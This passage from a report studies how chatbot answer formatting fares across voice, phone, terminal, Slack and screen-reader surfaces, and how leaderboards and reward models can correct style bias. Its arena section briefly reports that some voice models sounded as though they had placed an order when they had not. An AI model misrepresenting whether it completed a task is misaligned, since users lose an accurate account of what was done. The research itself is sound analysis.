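| Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| GPT Realtime | 875 | 962 | 926 | 1015 |

Before style control, the models rank in the same order whether people read or hear the answers, but Qwen's lead over GPT Realtime shrinks from 125 points when they read to 38 when they listen. On the usual Elo scale, this lowers Qwen's expected share of votes from 67% to 55%. Qwen's voice is a more likely cause than GPT Realtime's plain formatting, though that formatting should hurt it less aloud. Voters who rejected Qwen's spoken answers mostly complained about how they sounded, and GPT Realtime gains just as much ground with length and markdown controlled, going from 74 points behind to 15 ahead.

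The spoken votes don't reflect listening alone, either, because voters can read the transcripts and need to hear only three seconds of each answer, or about eight words at the speed of Broukhim and colleagues' main voice. Gosai and colleagues also found that one model's best voice won 30 percentage points more often than its worst.

Some researchers use readers' votes in place of listeners' votes. *AudioJudge* (2025) describes turning Chatbot Arena conversations into synthetic speech to simulate spoken preferences. This saves money, but it assumes that listeners would choose as the readers did, which is doubtful when an answer contains a table or runs for over a minute. *AudioJudge* also reports 508 new human judgments of 13 speech systems, on tasks that focus on tone of voice and delivery, where text votes would help little.

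Listeners' votes are also biased. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a leaderboard where paid participants hold live conversations with two anonymous models and vote for one. In some conversations, the model has to complete a task, such as ordering takeout. The voters' favorite, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74.6% of its tasks, while the most reliable model, a version of Grok Voice, completed 94.7%. Voters tended to prefer models that replied quickly and sounded natural, and some models sounded as though they had placed an order when they hadn't.

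## Phones, terminals and plain-text channels

Formatting can fail on a screen in three ways. The software may not render markdown, so the reader sees stray symbols. It may render the markdown correctly but in a layout that is hard to read, such as a wide table on a phone. Or a program may strip the markdown before the answer arrives, which also removes the structure the symbols carried and can easily make a table in a text message impossible to follow.

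### What survives on each surface

This table shows what typically happens to six kinds of formatting. The phone and screen-reader columns apply to apps or web pages that render markdown. The other three apply to software that passes the characters on unchanged.

| | Phone app | Terminal | Text message or plain email | Slack's own format | Screen reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | Take up much of the screen | Number signs | Number signs | Number signs | Users can jump between them |
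| Nested lists | Each level narrows the text | Hyphens and indents survive | Hyphens survive, indents may not | Hyphens | Users can move item by item |
| Tables | Wrap or scroll sideways | Line up until a row is too wide | Columns don't line up | Bars and hyphens | Users can move by row and column |
| Bold | Works | Double asterisks | Double asterisks | Double asterisks | Often silent |
| Links | Work | Brackets and full address | Brackets and full address | Brackets and full address | Users can jump between them |
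| Code | Long lines wrap or scroll | Intact, with backticks | Backticks, indents may go | Works | Some punctuation may be silent |

Settings can change many of these entries. Some terminal programs render part of markdown, for example by converting double asterisks into the control codes for bold. Most terminals print every character at the same size, though, so a heading can be bold or colored but not larger.

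### Terminals, messages and Slack

The original egg table lines up in a terminal, but a table whose rows are wider than the window does not. Suppose the model adds a column to the egg table:

```
| Yolk | Minutes | Good for               |
|------|---------|------------------------|
| Soft | 6       | Toast, ramen, salads   |
| Firm | 10      | Sandwiches, packing up |
```

Each row is 43 characters wide. A window with room for only 36, such as one pane of a split screen, would typically show this:

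```
| Yolk | Minutes | Good for         
      |
|------|---------|------------------
------|
| Soft | 6       | Toast, ramen, sal
ads   |
| Firm | 10      | Sandwiches, packi
ng up |
```

Many terminal windows fit 80 or more characters per line, but a table with a full sentence in each cell will overflow them. In text messages and plain email, even narrow tables usually lose their alignment, but short lists stay readable.

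Some chat apps have a formatting syntax of their own that resembles markdown, which causes a less obvious problem. Slack, a workplace messaging app, uses one called mrkdwn, which the company describes in Slack's *Text object* as "our proprietary contribution" to the markdown standard. Suppose a model sends these lines:

```
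## Boiling an egg
Start the timer **at once**.
Read the [full guide](address).
```

According to skills.cat's *slack mrkdwn*, a guide for programmers, a mrkdwn field shows such marks as literal text. The comparison in MagicBell's *Slack Text Formatting* implies that the app should have sent something like this:

```
*Boiling an egg*
Start the timer *at once*.
Read the <address|full guide>.
```

Mrkdwn has no headings, so the first line can only be bold. If a user pasted the Slack version into a markdown wiki, the link would break, and "at once" would appear in italics because single asterisks mean italics in standard markdown. For lists in Slack, Zapier's *Tips for formatting Slack messages* recommends typing an actual bullet symbol. For tables, Suptask's *Slack Markdown Full Guide* directs developers to a separate table component.

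Slack also offers a component that accepts standard markdown and converts it. Slack's *Markdown block* recommends it for apps that expect markdown from a language model, because the formatting can otherwise "get lost in translation". But skills.cat lists tables among its unsupported features. Unless Slack has added them since, the cooking times could still appear as bars and hyphens.

Users also move many answers to another surface after reading them. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), about a third of conversations in Claude's chat app and Cowork, a related product, produced a written deliverable such as a document or presentation. Among work conversations, 7% produced an email draft. A user may see a neatly rendered draft and then paste it into an email, a wiki or a web form that handles the formatting differently.

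GeorgiaGov's *Q&A*, a help page for website editors, explains that tables can show special characters on phones because of extra formatting pasted in from Word or Excel. The desktop version of the page still displays correctly, so an editor who checks only on a desktop will miss the problem.

### Tables and long answers on phones

Phone apps usually render markdown, so their users see few stray symbols, but they see less of the answer at once. According to the research review in *Quantifying the Cost of Manual Navigation* (2026), people understand short, simple texts about as well on a phone as on other devices, but they read long or dense passages much more slowly. The review attributes this to readers losing the surrounding context and using some of their attention to move around the document.

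Tables are especially awkward because scrolling sideways can hide the labels. *Presenting information on the small-screen interface* reports an early experiment in which 28 people looked up information in tables on a Palm IIIc handheld computer. Each table had 24 rows and was one, two or three screens wide (about 35, 70 or 105 characters). Horizontal scrolling made the searches harder than any other factor did. Phone screens are far better now, but a line of comfortably large text still isn't much longer than 35 characters, and three columns of short phrases can easily exceed that.

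Some websites avoid sideways scrolling by restacking a table, so that each entry appears under or beside its label. CivicPlus' *Editor Widget Tables on Mobile Devices* warns that its version puts no space between the label and the entry, and no clear line between one record and the next. The original egg table would turn into something like this:

```
YolkSoft
Minutes6
YolkFirm
Minutes10
```

CivicPlus considers tables safe when they contain only a few words and numbers. The University of St Andrews' *Are HTML tables on websites good for user experience and accessibility?* (2024) recommends two columns at most. Hoober's *Designing Mobile Tables* (2020) defends tables as the right way to present tabular data, but treats small screens as a separate problem because tables need so much room.

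These recommendations come mostly from experience, but an Adobe study, *Web Table Formatting Affects Readability on Mobile Devices* (Tensmeyer, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2023), provides experimental evidence. The researchers first surveyed people about how they use tables on phones and asked designers which choices matter most. They then ran three online experiments in which 590 paid participants answered questions about 28 tables, for a total of more than 14,000 trials.

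The project's code, *mobile table readability www 2023*, includes table designs with different amounts of padding, the blank space around each entry. Other designs have borders or striped rows, or keep a row, a column or both in view while the reader scrolls. The software blocks anyone who isn't using a phone.

People finished faster with less padding and with frozen headers. They preferred tables with striped rows and row borders, though these didn't make them faster. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much time a frozen header saves.

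This study measured preference and speed separately, which leaderboard votes don't do. Its results for stripes and borders support the suspicion that raters reward an orderly appearance for its own sake. But Tensmeyer and colleagues compared tables only with other tables, so their results don't show whether a phone user would do better with a sentence. A chat model also can't control the features they tested, because markdown has no marks for padding or frozen headers. The app's designers choose those, and the model chooses the number of columns and how much text goes in them.

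### Screen readers

Many blind and partially sighted people use a screen reader, which speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display. Unlike someone listening to a voice assistant, who needs plain sentences, a screen-reader user can jump between headings, skip through a list and move up and down the columns of a table, provided the page's code identifies them as headings, lists and tables. Rendered markdown can therefore serve these users better than plain prose.

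The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, require any structure that a page shows visually to also exist in its code. In *Tables on the web accessible?*, Haider and Yesilada (2020) checked more than 16,000 table elements from 925 pages against this rule and concluded that tables on the web were "unfortunately not" accessible. Tables in chat answers may do better than average, because standard markdown converters produce real table code.

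In *Find and Seek*, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested how much that code helps. Using their own devices and screen readers, 21 blind people looked up information on two kinds of page, one with real table code and one that only looked like a grid. With the real tables, they were faster at comparing several items and more accurate at finding an item that met several conditions.

Without table code, a screen reader would read the egg table in order as "Yolk, Minutes, Soft, 6, Firm, 10". With table code, a user who moves down from the 6 can hear "Firm, 10". If the same table arrives as raw markdown in an email, the user may hear "vertical bar" before every entry, depending on the punctuation settings. No single rule for reading tables in order would fix this, because tables vary so much. *Rendering Tables in Audio* (2004) identified 35 structural groups.

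An app that removed all formatting whenever it detected a screen reader would take away what these users rely on to navigate. Their needs are closer to a desktop reader's than to those of someone listening to a smart speaker.

### Why stripping markdown doesn't produce good prose

Before sending an answer as plain text, a developer can run it through a program that deletes the markdown symbols. With bold, this loses only the emphasis. With lists, it can change the meaning:

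```
- If the egg is straight from the fridge:
  - Add one minute.
  - Lower it in gently.
- Cool it under a cold tap.
```

If the program removes the hyphens, indents and line breaks, the reader gets this:

```
If the egg is straight from the fridge: Add one minute. Lower it in gently. Cool it under a cold tap.
```

Every word is still there, but the reader can't tell whether the last step applies to all eggs or only to cold ones. The indentation showed this, so keeping the line breaks alone wouldn't help.

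Tables can lose facts in the same way, especially when a cell is empty:

```
| Yolk | Small egg | Large egg |
|------|-----------|-----------|
| Soft | 5         | 6         |
| Firm |           | 10        |
```

Deleting the bars and hyphens leaves "Yolk Small egg Large egg Soft 5 6 Firm 10", where the 10 could belong to either size.

A more careful program could use the table's structure before deleting it and write one line per cell, such as "Firm yolk, large egg: 10 minutes." This would preserve the facts but read like a database. Someone who knew the user had large eggs might leave out the small ones and write, "A large egg takes six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a firm one." A fixed rule can't make that choice from the rows and columns alone, so good prose requires a model or a person to rewrite the answer, or a model that writes prose in the first place.

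Removing Markdown can also cause problems with links and code. Deleting a link's address leaves the words "full guide" with no way to reach the guide, while keeping it puts a long string in the middle of a sentence. A crude program that deletes every pair of asterisks turns `2**3`, which means two to the power of three in Python, into `23`.

*Towards Optimizing OCR for Accessibility* (2022) suggests what readers lose when text has no formatting. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns pictures of text into characters and often drops the original layout. Participants correctly identified the subheadings 18.75% of the time in unformatted text and 68.75% of the time when the important text was bold. On a separate reading task, accuracy rose from 25% with no visual cues to 81.25% with emphasis and structure. The median time fell from 91 seconds to 20 with bold alone.

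All of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably only 16 participants. The differences are still large, but they apply to text that has lost its formatting. A model that writes plain text from the start can show structure with paragraphs and words such as "first" and "otherwise".

### No preference study compares devices

No published study seems to have asked people to judge the same chatbot answers on a phone and on a desktop. The closest is *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). Its participants compared answers in two side-by-side boxes while software recorded their gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. In randomly chosen cases, the researchers told the models to use bullet points, to see whether structure changed where people looked. Repeating the study on phones would be informative.

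Other recent work covers only part of the question. *Exploring Mobile Touch Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) studied people using touch to edit text with language models on phones. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and Grok gave much shorter answers through their voice interfaces than through their text interfaces, while GPT's answers were about the same length in both. The paper didn't report phone and desktop text separately.

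A good comparison of phones and desktops would have to give people the same questions on both, because they choose to ask different ones on each. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 37.5 million Microsoft Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour, while work and technology led on desktops during business hours. Searching for information about food and drink made the monthly top ten on phones but not on desktops, so the egg question is more typical of phones.

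Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that a desktop assistant should aim for dense information and a phone assistant might aim for brevity. That is a reasonable guess from the topics, but they didn't test whether users preferred it.

### How use divides among surfaces

The Copilot study ranks topics by device but doesn't give each device's share of conversations, and it excludes business accounts. The most useful split is in Sensor Tower's *State of Mobile 2026* (2026), which reports that ten leading AI assistants had more than 200 million users in the United States by the end of 2025. About 110 million of them used only the mobile apps and about 16% used both apps and websites, which leaves roughly 30% who used only websites. At the start of 2024, website-only users outnumbered app-only users by nearly 30 million to 13 million.

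These figures count users rather than answers, so someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who asks fifty a day. Sensor Tower also adds up the users of ten products, so a person who uses two of them may be counted twice. Website visitors may be on a phone rather than a desktop.

AIgazine's *Desktop vs Mobile*, however, cites Similarweb figures in which only 30% of ChatGPT's traffic was mobile, with similar shares for Gemini and Copilot. These figures appear to cover website visits and leave out apps, which is a large omission because the ChatGPT app alone reached one billion monthly users worldwide in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower (2026).

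The AI companies publish less about which devices people use than about which topics they discuss. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 but doesn't break them down by device. It also excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Anthropic's June report separates chat and Cowork from Claude Code, its coding tool, and from the API, but doesn't give each one's share of total use.

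Claude Code's share of use would still be a poor measure of terminal use, because programmers also run it outside the terminal. API call counts would be misleading too. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), Claude Code accounts for a large part of the sampled API traffic, but Claude Code splits each job into many smaller calls, and a person may read only the final result. None of these sources reports how much use is by voice, and some of Sensor Tower's app users may be listening to their answers.

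The best figures therefore cover consumer apps and websites, which usually render markdown. They mostly miss the places where it fails, such as terminals, other companies' products, and the emails and forms people paste answers into. A developer who relied on these figures would probably overestimate how often formatting displays as intended. In the earlier invented example, two-thirds of use had to be on surfaces that render markdown to justify formatting every answer. Public data can't show whether a particular model has enough such use, but the developer's own records might.

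## Telling the model where its answer will appear

A developer may know from its records that most of its users read answers in a terminal, but the model receives only the conversation. Unless someone adds a description of the display, the model has to rely on clues in the user's wording or on the default style it learned in training.

### What the model has to go on

A conversation reaches an OpenAI model as a list of messages. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the company whose app uses the model, and user messages from the person asking. Any of them can mention how the answer will be displayed, but none has to. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that a model in an API application "has no way of knowing" whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that user sees.

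OpenAI has more control in ChatGPT, where it writes the system messages and builds the display. In voice mode, it uses a system message to tell the model the current mode. Under the Spec, the model should then keep its answers to a reasonable length for speech and give a short overview instead of a long list. If a user asks what to consider when planning a birthday party, the recommended reply mentions the venue, guests, food and decorations in one sentence and offers a detailed list. Listeners in Cho and colleagues' tests preferred answers written under similar instructions.

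Users can also tell the model where its answer will appear. In the Spec, OpenAI classes the use of markdown as a guideline, the lowest of five levels of instruction. Context alone can override a guideline, so "I'm reading this in a terminal" should be enough to make the model stop using markdown. But developers' instructions outrank users', so the remark carries less authority if the developer has written "Reply to the user with markdown". Under the Spec, models should also follow the intent behind an instruction, and a developer who asked for markdown presumably wanted readable answers, so a model could reasonably choose either markdown or plain text.

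When a developer limits the length of a reply, OpenAI already tells the model the limit, because otherwise the answer might stop in the middle of a sentence. An app could report the width of its window or its lack of markdown support in the same way, but maximum length is the only such setting in the October 2025 Spec.

### The "interactive" setting

OpenAI once planned something closer to a display setting. *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented the first draft of the Spec as a guide to behavior in both ChatGPT and the API. That draft, as copied in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, included a setting called "interactive". It was on by default, and the model would use markdown, write in a chatty style and ask clarifying questions. Turning it off would make the model use minimal formatting and drop the chattiness.

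One switch therefore controlled both conversation and formatting, which don't always go together:

| | Software renders markdown | Software doesn't render markdown |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes part in the conversation | Chat web page | Terminal, text message, voice assistant |
| No one replies to the model | Report posted to a wiki | Code inserted into a file |

"On" suits the chat page and "off" suits the code file. Neither setting suits a terminal user who wants a conversation without stray formatting symbols, or a team that wants a formatted report without questions at the end.

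In the October 2025 Spec, which doesn't list the setting, OpenAI asks the model to assume that a person is taking part unless the request indicates otherwise. A request might do so by requiring JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer asks for a web form "with no markdown formatting". The right reply is the bare code, because a program might insert it directly into a file. Without those four words in the request, the right reply has an introductory line and formatting around the code.

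This guidance is more useful for distinguishing people from programs than for distinguishing one display from another. In another example, the developer's app accepts replies only as function calls, each with text for the user in a field called "body". This structure determines how the program receives the reply, but the model still has no information about whether the app renders markdown in that field.

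### API defaults from o1 to GPT-6.2

The Spec kept markdown as the general default, but according to OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, the company's reasoning models avoid markdown in the API, starting with the version of o1 dated December 17, 2024. A developer who wants markdown has to put the words "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the developer message.

GPT-5 also left markdown out by default, and OpenAI again offered a prompt to restore it. Under the version quoted in *FYI*, the model should use markdown "only where semantically correct", such as for code, lists and tables. OpenAI describes such prompts as "largely successful".

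| Model | Formatting in the API | How OpenAI suggests changing it |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) and later reasoning models | Avoids markdown | "Formatting re-enabled" |
| GPT-5 | No markdown in final answers | A prompt asking for markdown where it fits |
| GPT-5.5 | "Highly steerable"; no stated markdown default | A prompt making plain paragraphs the default |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tends to use lists, tables and markdown | A prompt asking for paragraphs |
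| GPT-6.2 Astra | More concise; no stated markdown default | Prompts about style and audience |

The October 2025 version of the Spec, which OpenAI published after GPT-5 came out, calls for answers in markdown "unless otherwise specified". GPT-5's plain answers could be consistent with that rule if OpenAI itself specified otherwise. It can insert system messages that developers don't see, and a forum user in *Is it possible to enforce gpt-5 to output markdown* blamed such a message for the plain answers. OpenAI also acknowledges in the Spec that its models don't fully follow it yet.

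OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither summary mentions a change to the markdown rule, so markdown is probably still the official default. The newer models seem closer to that default than GPT-5 was. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and markdown, and advises developers to specify if they want prose with less formatting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the newest guide, describes a more concise and direct model but doesn't discuss markdown.

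A developer who built a text-message service on GPT-5 may never have needed to forbid markdown in the prompt. If they switch to GPT-6 Astra and keep the same prompt, customers could start receiving texts with number signs and vertical bars in them.

Some of OpenAI's style changes apply to several surfaces. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to give fewer "bullet-heavy responses". The change should reduce clutter in a terminal, but it also removes some lists that would have helped people on a web page.

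### The cost of each default

With a markdown default, the people who lose are those whose software doesn't render it. Mathematics makes this worse, because the Spec's default includes LaTeX, a notation for typesetting equations. Asked for the derivative of x², a model following the Spec's example would send this:

```
\[ \frac{d}{dx} x^2 = 2x \]
```

A web page that supports LaTeX shows a neat equation. Someone reading a text message would be better off with "The derivative is 2x."

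Defaulting to plain text hurts people whose software can display formatting. *The stupid decision to remove markdowns from the GPT-5 API's JSON response* describes a display its author had built to turn markdown into styled web pages, which stopped working properly with GPT-5. In *Issues rendering markdown format when model was set to 'gpt-5-nano'*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4.1 mini found that code and equations arrived as plain text or with inconsistent formatting. o3 probably also lost votes on Showdown because its API output was plain.

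The invented example from earlier helps compare these costs. In it, always formatting averages −0.12, never formatting 0, and matching the surface +0.36. Suppose developers correct the default in a share s of the cases it doesn't suit. The average values are then

markdown default: −0.12 + 0.48s

plain default: 0.36s

The choice of default matters much less when nearly all developers describe their display. If developers correct half of the unsuitable cases, the markdown default averages 0.12 and the plain default 0.18. If they correct 90%, the averages are 0.31 and 0.32.

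But s may not be the same for both defaults. Stray asterisks are obvious, while a developer who receives clean paragraphs may not realize that the model could have used a table. If developers correct 90% of the unwanted markdown but only half of the missing markdown, the markdown default does better, by 0.31 to 0.18. The forum complaints show that some developers notice missing markdown, though they tend to be people whose software depended on it.

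Software can repair unwanted markdown more easily than missing markdown. It can strip markdown, though nested lists and tables lose some structure, but adding sensible headings and tables to plain paragraphs takes another model. Plain text can also contain some structure. In *OpenAI reasoning models*, Willison mistook o3-mini's use of the "•" character in place of markdown bullets for a bug. Terminals and text messages can usually display that character, so it was a sensible choice for those surfaces.

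### Instructions that fail or fade

Developers have reported mixed results with "Formatting re-enabled". In *O3-mini API*, one developer fixed missing code formatting by adding the phrase to the start of the user's message, even though OpenAI's instructions say to put it in the developer message. In *`o3` / `o4-mini` Restore Markdown Formatting*, another developer put the phrase at the beginning of the request and still got unformatted text from both models. Someone replied with a suggestion to use the direct instruction "always answer in markdown".

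GPT-5 drew similar complaints. A developer in *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5* wished for "dependable rich Markdown formatting" and said getting it "used to be so easy". People post on support forums mostly when something goes wrong, so these reports show that instructions sometimes fail but not how often.

Dartmouth's *Tips for Using the GPT-5 Family of Models*, a help page for the college's own chat service, quotes OpenAI's statement that adherence to markdown instructions in a system prompt can occasionally "degrade over the course of a long conversation". OpenAI recommends repeating the instruction every three to five user messages, which it reports gave consistent results. Dartmouth advises its users to enter the formatting instructions themselves and repeat them when necessary.

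When GPT-5 stops following an instruction to use markdown, it goes back to plain text. A model that defaults to markdown would probably go back to markdown, so a terminal user might get plain text for ten turns and then a table. The default therefore matters in long conversations even when the developer has described the display at the start.

Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's API puts the contents of its general instructions field after the conversation instead of before it. A line such as "The user is reading this in a terminal" would then come last each time, like a reminder, and the app could update it for every request. OpenAI recommends the field for guidance that applies only to the current request. The new position may improve formatting, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it does.

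Describing the display in the separate field is also safer than editing the first message when a user moves from a laptop to a phone. If an app changes an earlier developer message partway through a conversation, GPT-6.2 loses its saved reasoning from previous turns, and OpenAI warns that the model's answers can get worse. Developers can't use prompt caching, which reuses work on repeated input, for instructions in that field, but one sentence takes little extra processing.

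### Testing a stated surface

OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 gives no failure rate. Newer models may do better, since OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as stronger at following instructions in general than its earlier models. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec. A model could score well overall on such tests and still have a formatting problem that appears only after twenty turns.

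A more specific test would be to state the surface once at the start of a long conversation, then ask comparable questions at turns 1, 10 and 30. If the surface is a terminal, a program could count the headings, bold phrases and tables in each answer. Repeating the conversation with reminders would show how much they help, and repeating it with no stated surface would show whether the model was following the instruction or writing plain text by default.

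The test should also include questions that invite formatting, such as a request to compare five phones. Models often answer short factual questions in plain text anyway, so a model could pass those without using the information about the display.

### Describing the display or prescribing the format

A developer can either describe the surface ("Answers appear in a terminal 80 characters wide") or set rules for the format ("Use short paragraphs and no tables"). OpenAI's sample prompts mostly set rules. The sample in its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* makes plain paragraphs the default for conversation, explanations and reports, and allows headings, bold and lists when the user asks for them or when prose would be harder to scan. The GPT-6 sample limits lists to information that is parallel, sequential or easier to compare in a list.

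These prompts would reduce formatting in a terminal but still allow a table comparing five phones, because neither mentions the display. The idea that lists are easier to scan also assumes that the user is looking at the text.

A rule such as "no markdown" may not stop a model from writing an equation in LaTeX or putting a long web address in an answer that a speech system will read aloud. A description of where the answer will appear covers such cases if the model can work out what they would look or sound like. But it leaves more to the model's judgment, and a small model may not connect "80 characters wide" with the length of a table row.

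One of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 prompts tells the model that the app collapses the progress updates it posts during long tasks when the final answer is shown. The prompt then asks for a final answer that makes sense without the updates. Giving the reason should help the model with cases the rule doesn't mention, such as an abbreviation it introduced in an update.

Coding agents also read instructions from project files such as AGENTS.md. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to these files than earlier models, and strongly recommends checking them. If a file asks for detailed markdown reports meant for a web page, that instruction could also affect what the agent prints in a terminal.

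For some work, the model can check the result itself. OpenAI advises developers to have GPT-5.5 render visual work and inspect the layout, clipping and spacing before finishing. A chat app could similarly render a wide table at the width of the user's phone and return the image to the model. This would add delay, so it makes more sense for a long report than for an egg recipe. It also wouldn't help if the user later pasted the report into an email.

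### Why the reward can stay the same

An instruction changes only the answers in conversations that include it. If an app leaves it out, its users still get the model's default style, including any excess formatting that training produced.

Describing the display in the training prompts doesn't solve this either if graders still judge every answer as it looks on a rendered page, because formatting still adds 0.6 to the reward.

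Suppose the words "in a terminal" reduce the reference model's share of formatted answers from 30% to 2%. With β = 0.1, training still multiplies the odds of formatting by about 403. This raises the share from 2% to 89%, so the model learns to ignore an instruction it followed at first. Even if the words had reduced the share to 0.1%, training would raise it to 29%.

That calculation assumes no other part of the reward depends on whether the model followed the instruction. If a second grader subtracted 1 point for formatting in a terminal, the net reward for formatting would be −0.4, and training would reduce the 2% to about 0.04%. Developers train models to follow instructions, which is one reason real models follow many formatting requests despite a general preference for markdown.

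A program can check whether a response follows "no markdown" by searching for the symbols. The same kind of search can't determine whether a response suits a user who says "I'm reading this on my phone", because a table with two short columns may be fine while one with five columns may not. To grade that response, a person or judge model has to see it at the width of a phone screen or make a good guess at how it would look.

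## Correcting labels, judge models and rankings

Telling a model where its answer will appear helps little if training still rewards how the answer looks on a web page. Developers and leaderboard operators can adjust the judgments afterward, change what the judge receives, or collect new labels in the settings where people use the answers.

### Style control and formatting penalties

Style control takes little extra work because it reuses votes a leaderboard already has. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a different voting site, reports that Arena has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025.

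The earlier invented values, with formatting worth +0.6 on a rendered page and −1.2 in a terminal, can illustrate what the adjustment removes. Model A formats everything, B formats nothing, and C formats only where software will render it. B's content is better by 0.2. Style control uses votes cast on the rendered page.

| Model | Page | Terminal | Page votes after style control |
|---|---|---|---|
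| A | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

B now ranks first, and A and C tie, although C is far better than A in a terminal. If 60% of use is on surfaces that render markdown, C is the most useful model overall, averaging 0.36, compared with 0.2 for B and −0.12 for A. Style control removes the advantage C gets from helpful formatting where markdown renders, and it doesn't account for C's restraint elsewhere.

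The adjusted order resembles the terminal order here only because B has the best content. If A's content were better than B's by 0.1, style control would rank A first, but a terminal user would still rank it last.

In practice, these adjustments can be large. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Controlling for formatting alone moved one Mistral model from 3rd to 24th among 116 models and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. A fuller control that added length and features of the language moved 36 models by at least ten places. The more a model formatted, the further its rating fell under the formatting control (a correlation of −0.98 between formatting and rating change).

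Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings, with and without the formatting control, against seven benchmarks of ability. The control slightly lowered the correlation with every one. The correlation with the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. If formatting only distracted voters from ability, the correlations should have risen. None of the seven changes is statistically clear, and the benchmarks don't measure how easy an answer is to read. The comparison therefore can't show that the control removed something useful, but it also doesn't support the idea that the adjusted ranking measures ability better.

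A single weight for each feature also hides differences between tasks. Across all the French votes, code blocks had almost no association with winning. But an answer with one standard deviation more code blocks than its rival had 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted requests by keyword, but a control based on the average would be wrong for both kinds of request.

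Surfaces could have separate weights too. A leaderboard with some votes from terminals could fit

P(A beats B on surface s) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ_s·φ)

where γ_s is the weight of formatting on surface s. This needs only a few new numbers per surface instead of a new score for every model, so a modest number of terminal votes might be enough. *RSI Arena* already estimates separate style weights for its two stages of voting. The formula assumes that surfaces differ only in how people value formatting. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) uses a more flexible model in which each competitor's whole score depends on the context. That could also cover a model whose explanations are hard to follow by ear, but it would take many more votes.

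The training counterpart of style control is a penalty on formatted answers. In the invented example, subtracting 0.6 from their reward returns the share of formatted answers to 30%. Subtracting 1 would cut the share to under 1% and raise the average value from −0.04 to about 0. No fixed penalty can reach the 0.36 available from matching formatting to the surface, because the penalty is the same on the web page and in the terminal.

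More sophisticated methods that aim for neutrality, such as *SteerRM*, have the same limit. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) likewise treats a 50% win rate for formatted answers as ideal, even though readers of a rendered page may find formatted answers more useful.

Corrections can also have side effects. When Wang and colleagues reweighted their training pairs, the reward model got worse on some safety questions, which they traced to a small class of pairs. But the weights they calculated for one size of Gemma 2 also worked on a smaller and a larger version, so a developer may not have to repeat the whole procedure for each model.

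### Putting both answers in one format

Another approach is to convert both answers to the same format before anyone compares them. *Judging the Judges* recommends this for comparing models, but it wasn't one of the nine strategies the paper tested. In the three-model example, perfect conversion would give the same scores as style control: 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. Because conversion removes the difference in formatting instead of estimating its effect, it doesn't require separating the effect of formatting from that of length.

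Formatting all the answers alike suits questions about content alone. A team testing whether o3 explains chemistry better than its rivals can do this so that o3's plain API output doesn't count against it. But choosing a format is part of writing a good answer, and a model that puts egg cooking times in a table and a condolence note in paragraphs would get no credit over one that does the reverse.

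Conversion can also change the content. A program that strips markdown may lose the structure of a nested list, while a language model that rewrites the answer may fix an unclear sentence or drop a condition. A team could check for this by asking people to answer factual questions from the original and converted versions.

Conversion hides nothing that matters when users see only the converted text. For example, if a text-message service runs every answer through the same converter, judges should read the converted text too. A model whose tables come out garbled would then rightly lose.

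A simpler method leaves the answers unchanged and tells the judge to ignore their format. The judge prompt in *Reward Auditor* (2025) lists markdown, bullets and bold among the things to disregard, and tells the judge to treat a plain block of text and a well-formatted list equally if their content is equally good. This adds only a paragraph to the prompt, but a judge may not be able to follow it. Even if it can, ignoring format is wrong when a phone user needs to find one number in a long answer, because formatting can make the number easier to find.

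### Judges that know the surface

A judge could take into account where the answer will appear when assessing its format, instead of ignoring format. No published test seems to have varied the display surface in a judge's prompt, but Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested other missing context in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They took 1,881 questions that needed more detail, such as whether coffee is good for you, and had language models write follow-up questions and answers, such as whether the user has high blood pressure. Some follow-ups concerned format, for instance whether the user wanted steps or a summary.

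The table shows how often each model won when GPT-4o competed with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rest were ties.

| Who received the context | Model judges: GPT-4o–Gemini | People: GPT-4o–Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 39%–53% | 40%–49% |
| Judges only | 54%–46% | 41%–51% |
| Judges and the competing models | 68%–32% | 53%–33% |

Giving context only to the judges reversed the model judges' ranking but hardly affected people's choices. People changed their preference when the competing models could use the context too. If information about the display surface works similarly, adding "the user is on a phone" to a judge's prompt may change the ranking without bringing it closer to what phone users would choose. The human figures come from at most 100 questions per row, so a moderate shift in people's choices could have gone unnoticed.

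Context also increased agreement among model judges by about 3 to 11 percentage points, and both people and models gave style, tone, length or formatting as their reason less often. But judges can agree and still be wrong. For example, five judges who all assume that phone users hate tables might all misjudge a table with two short columns.

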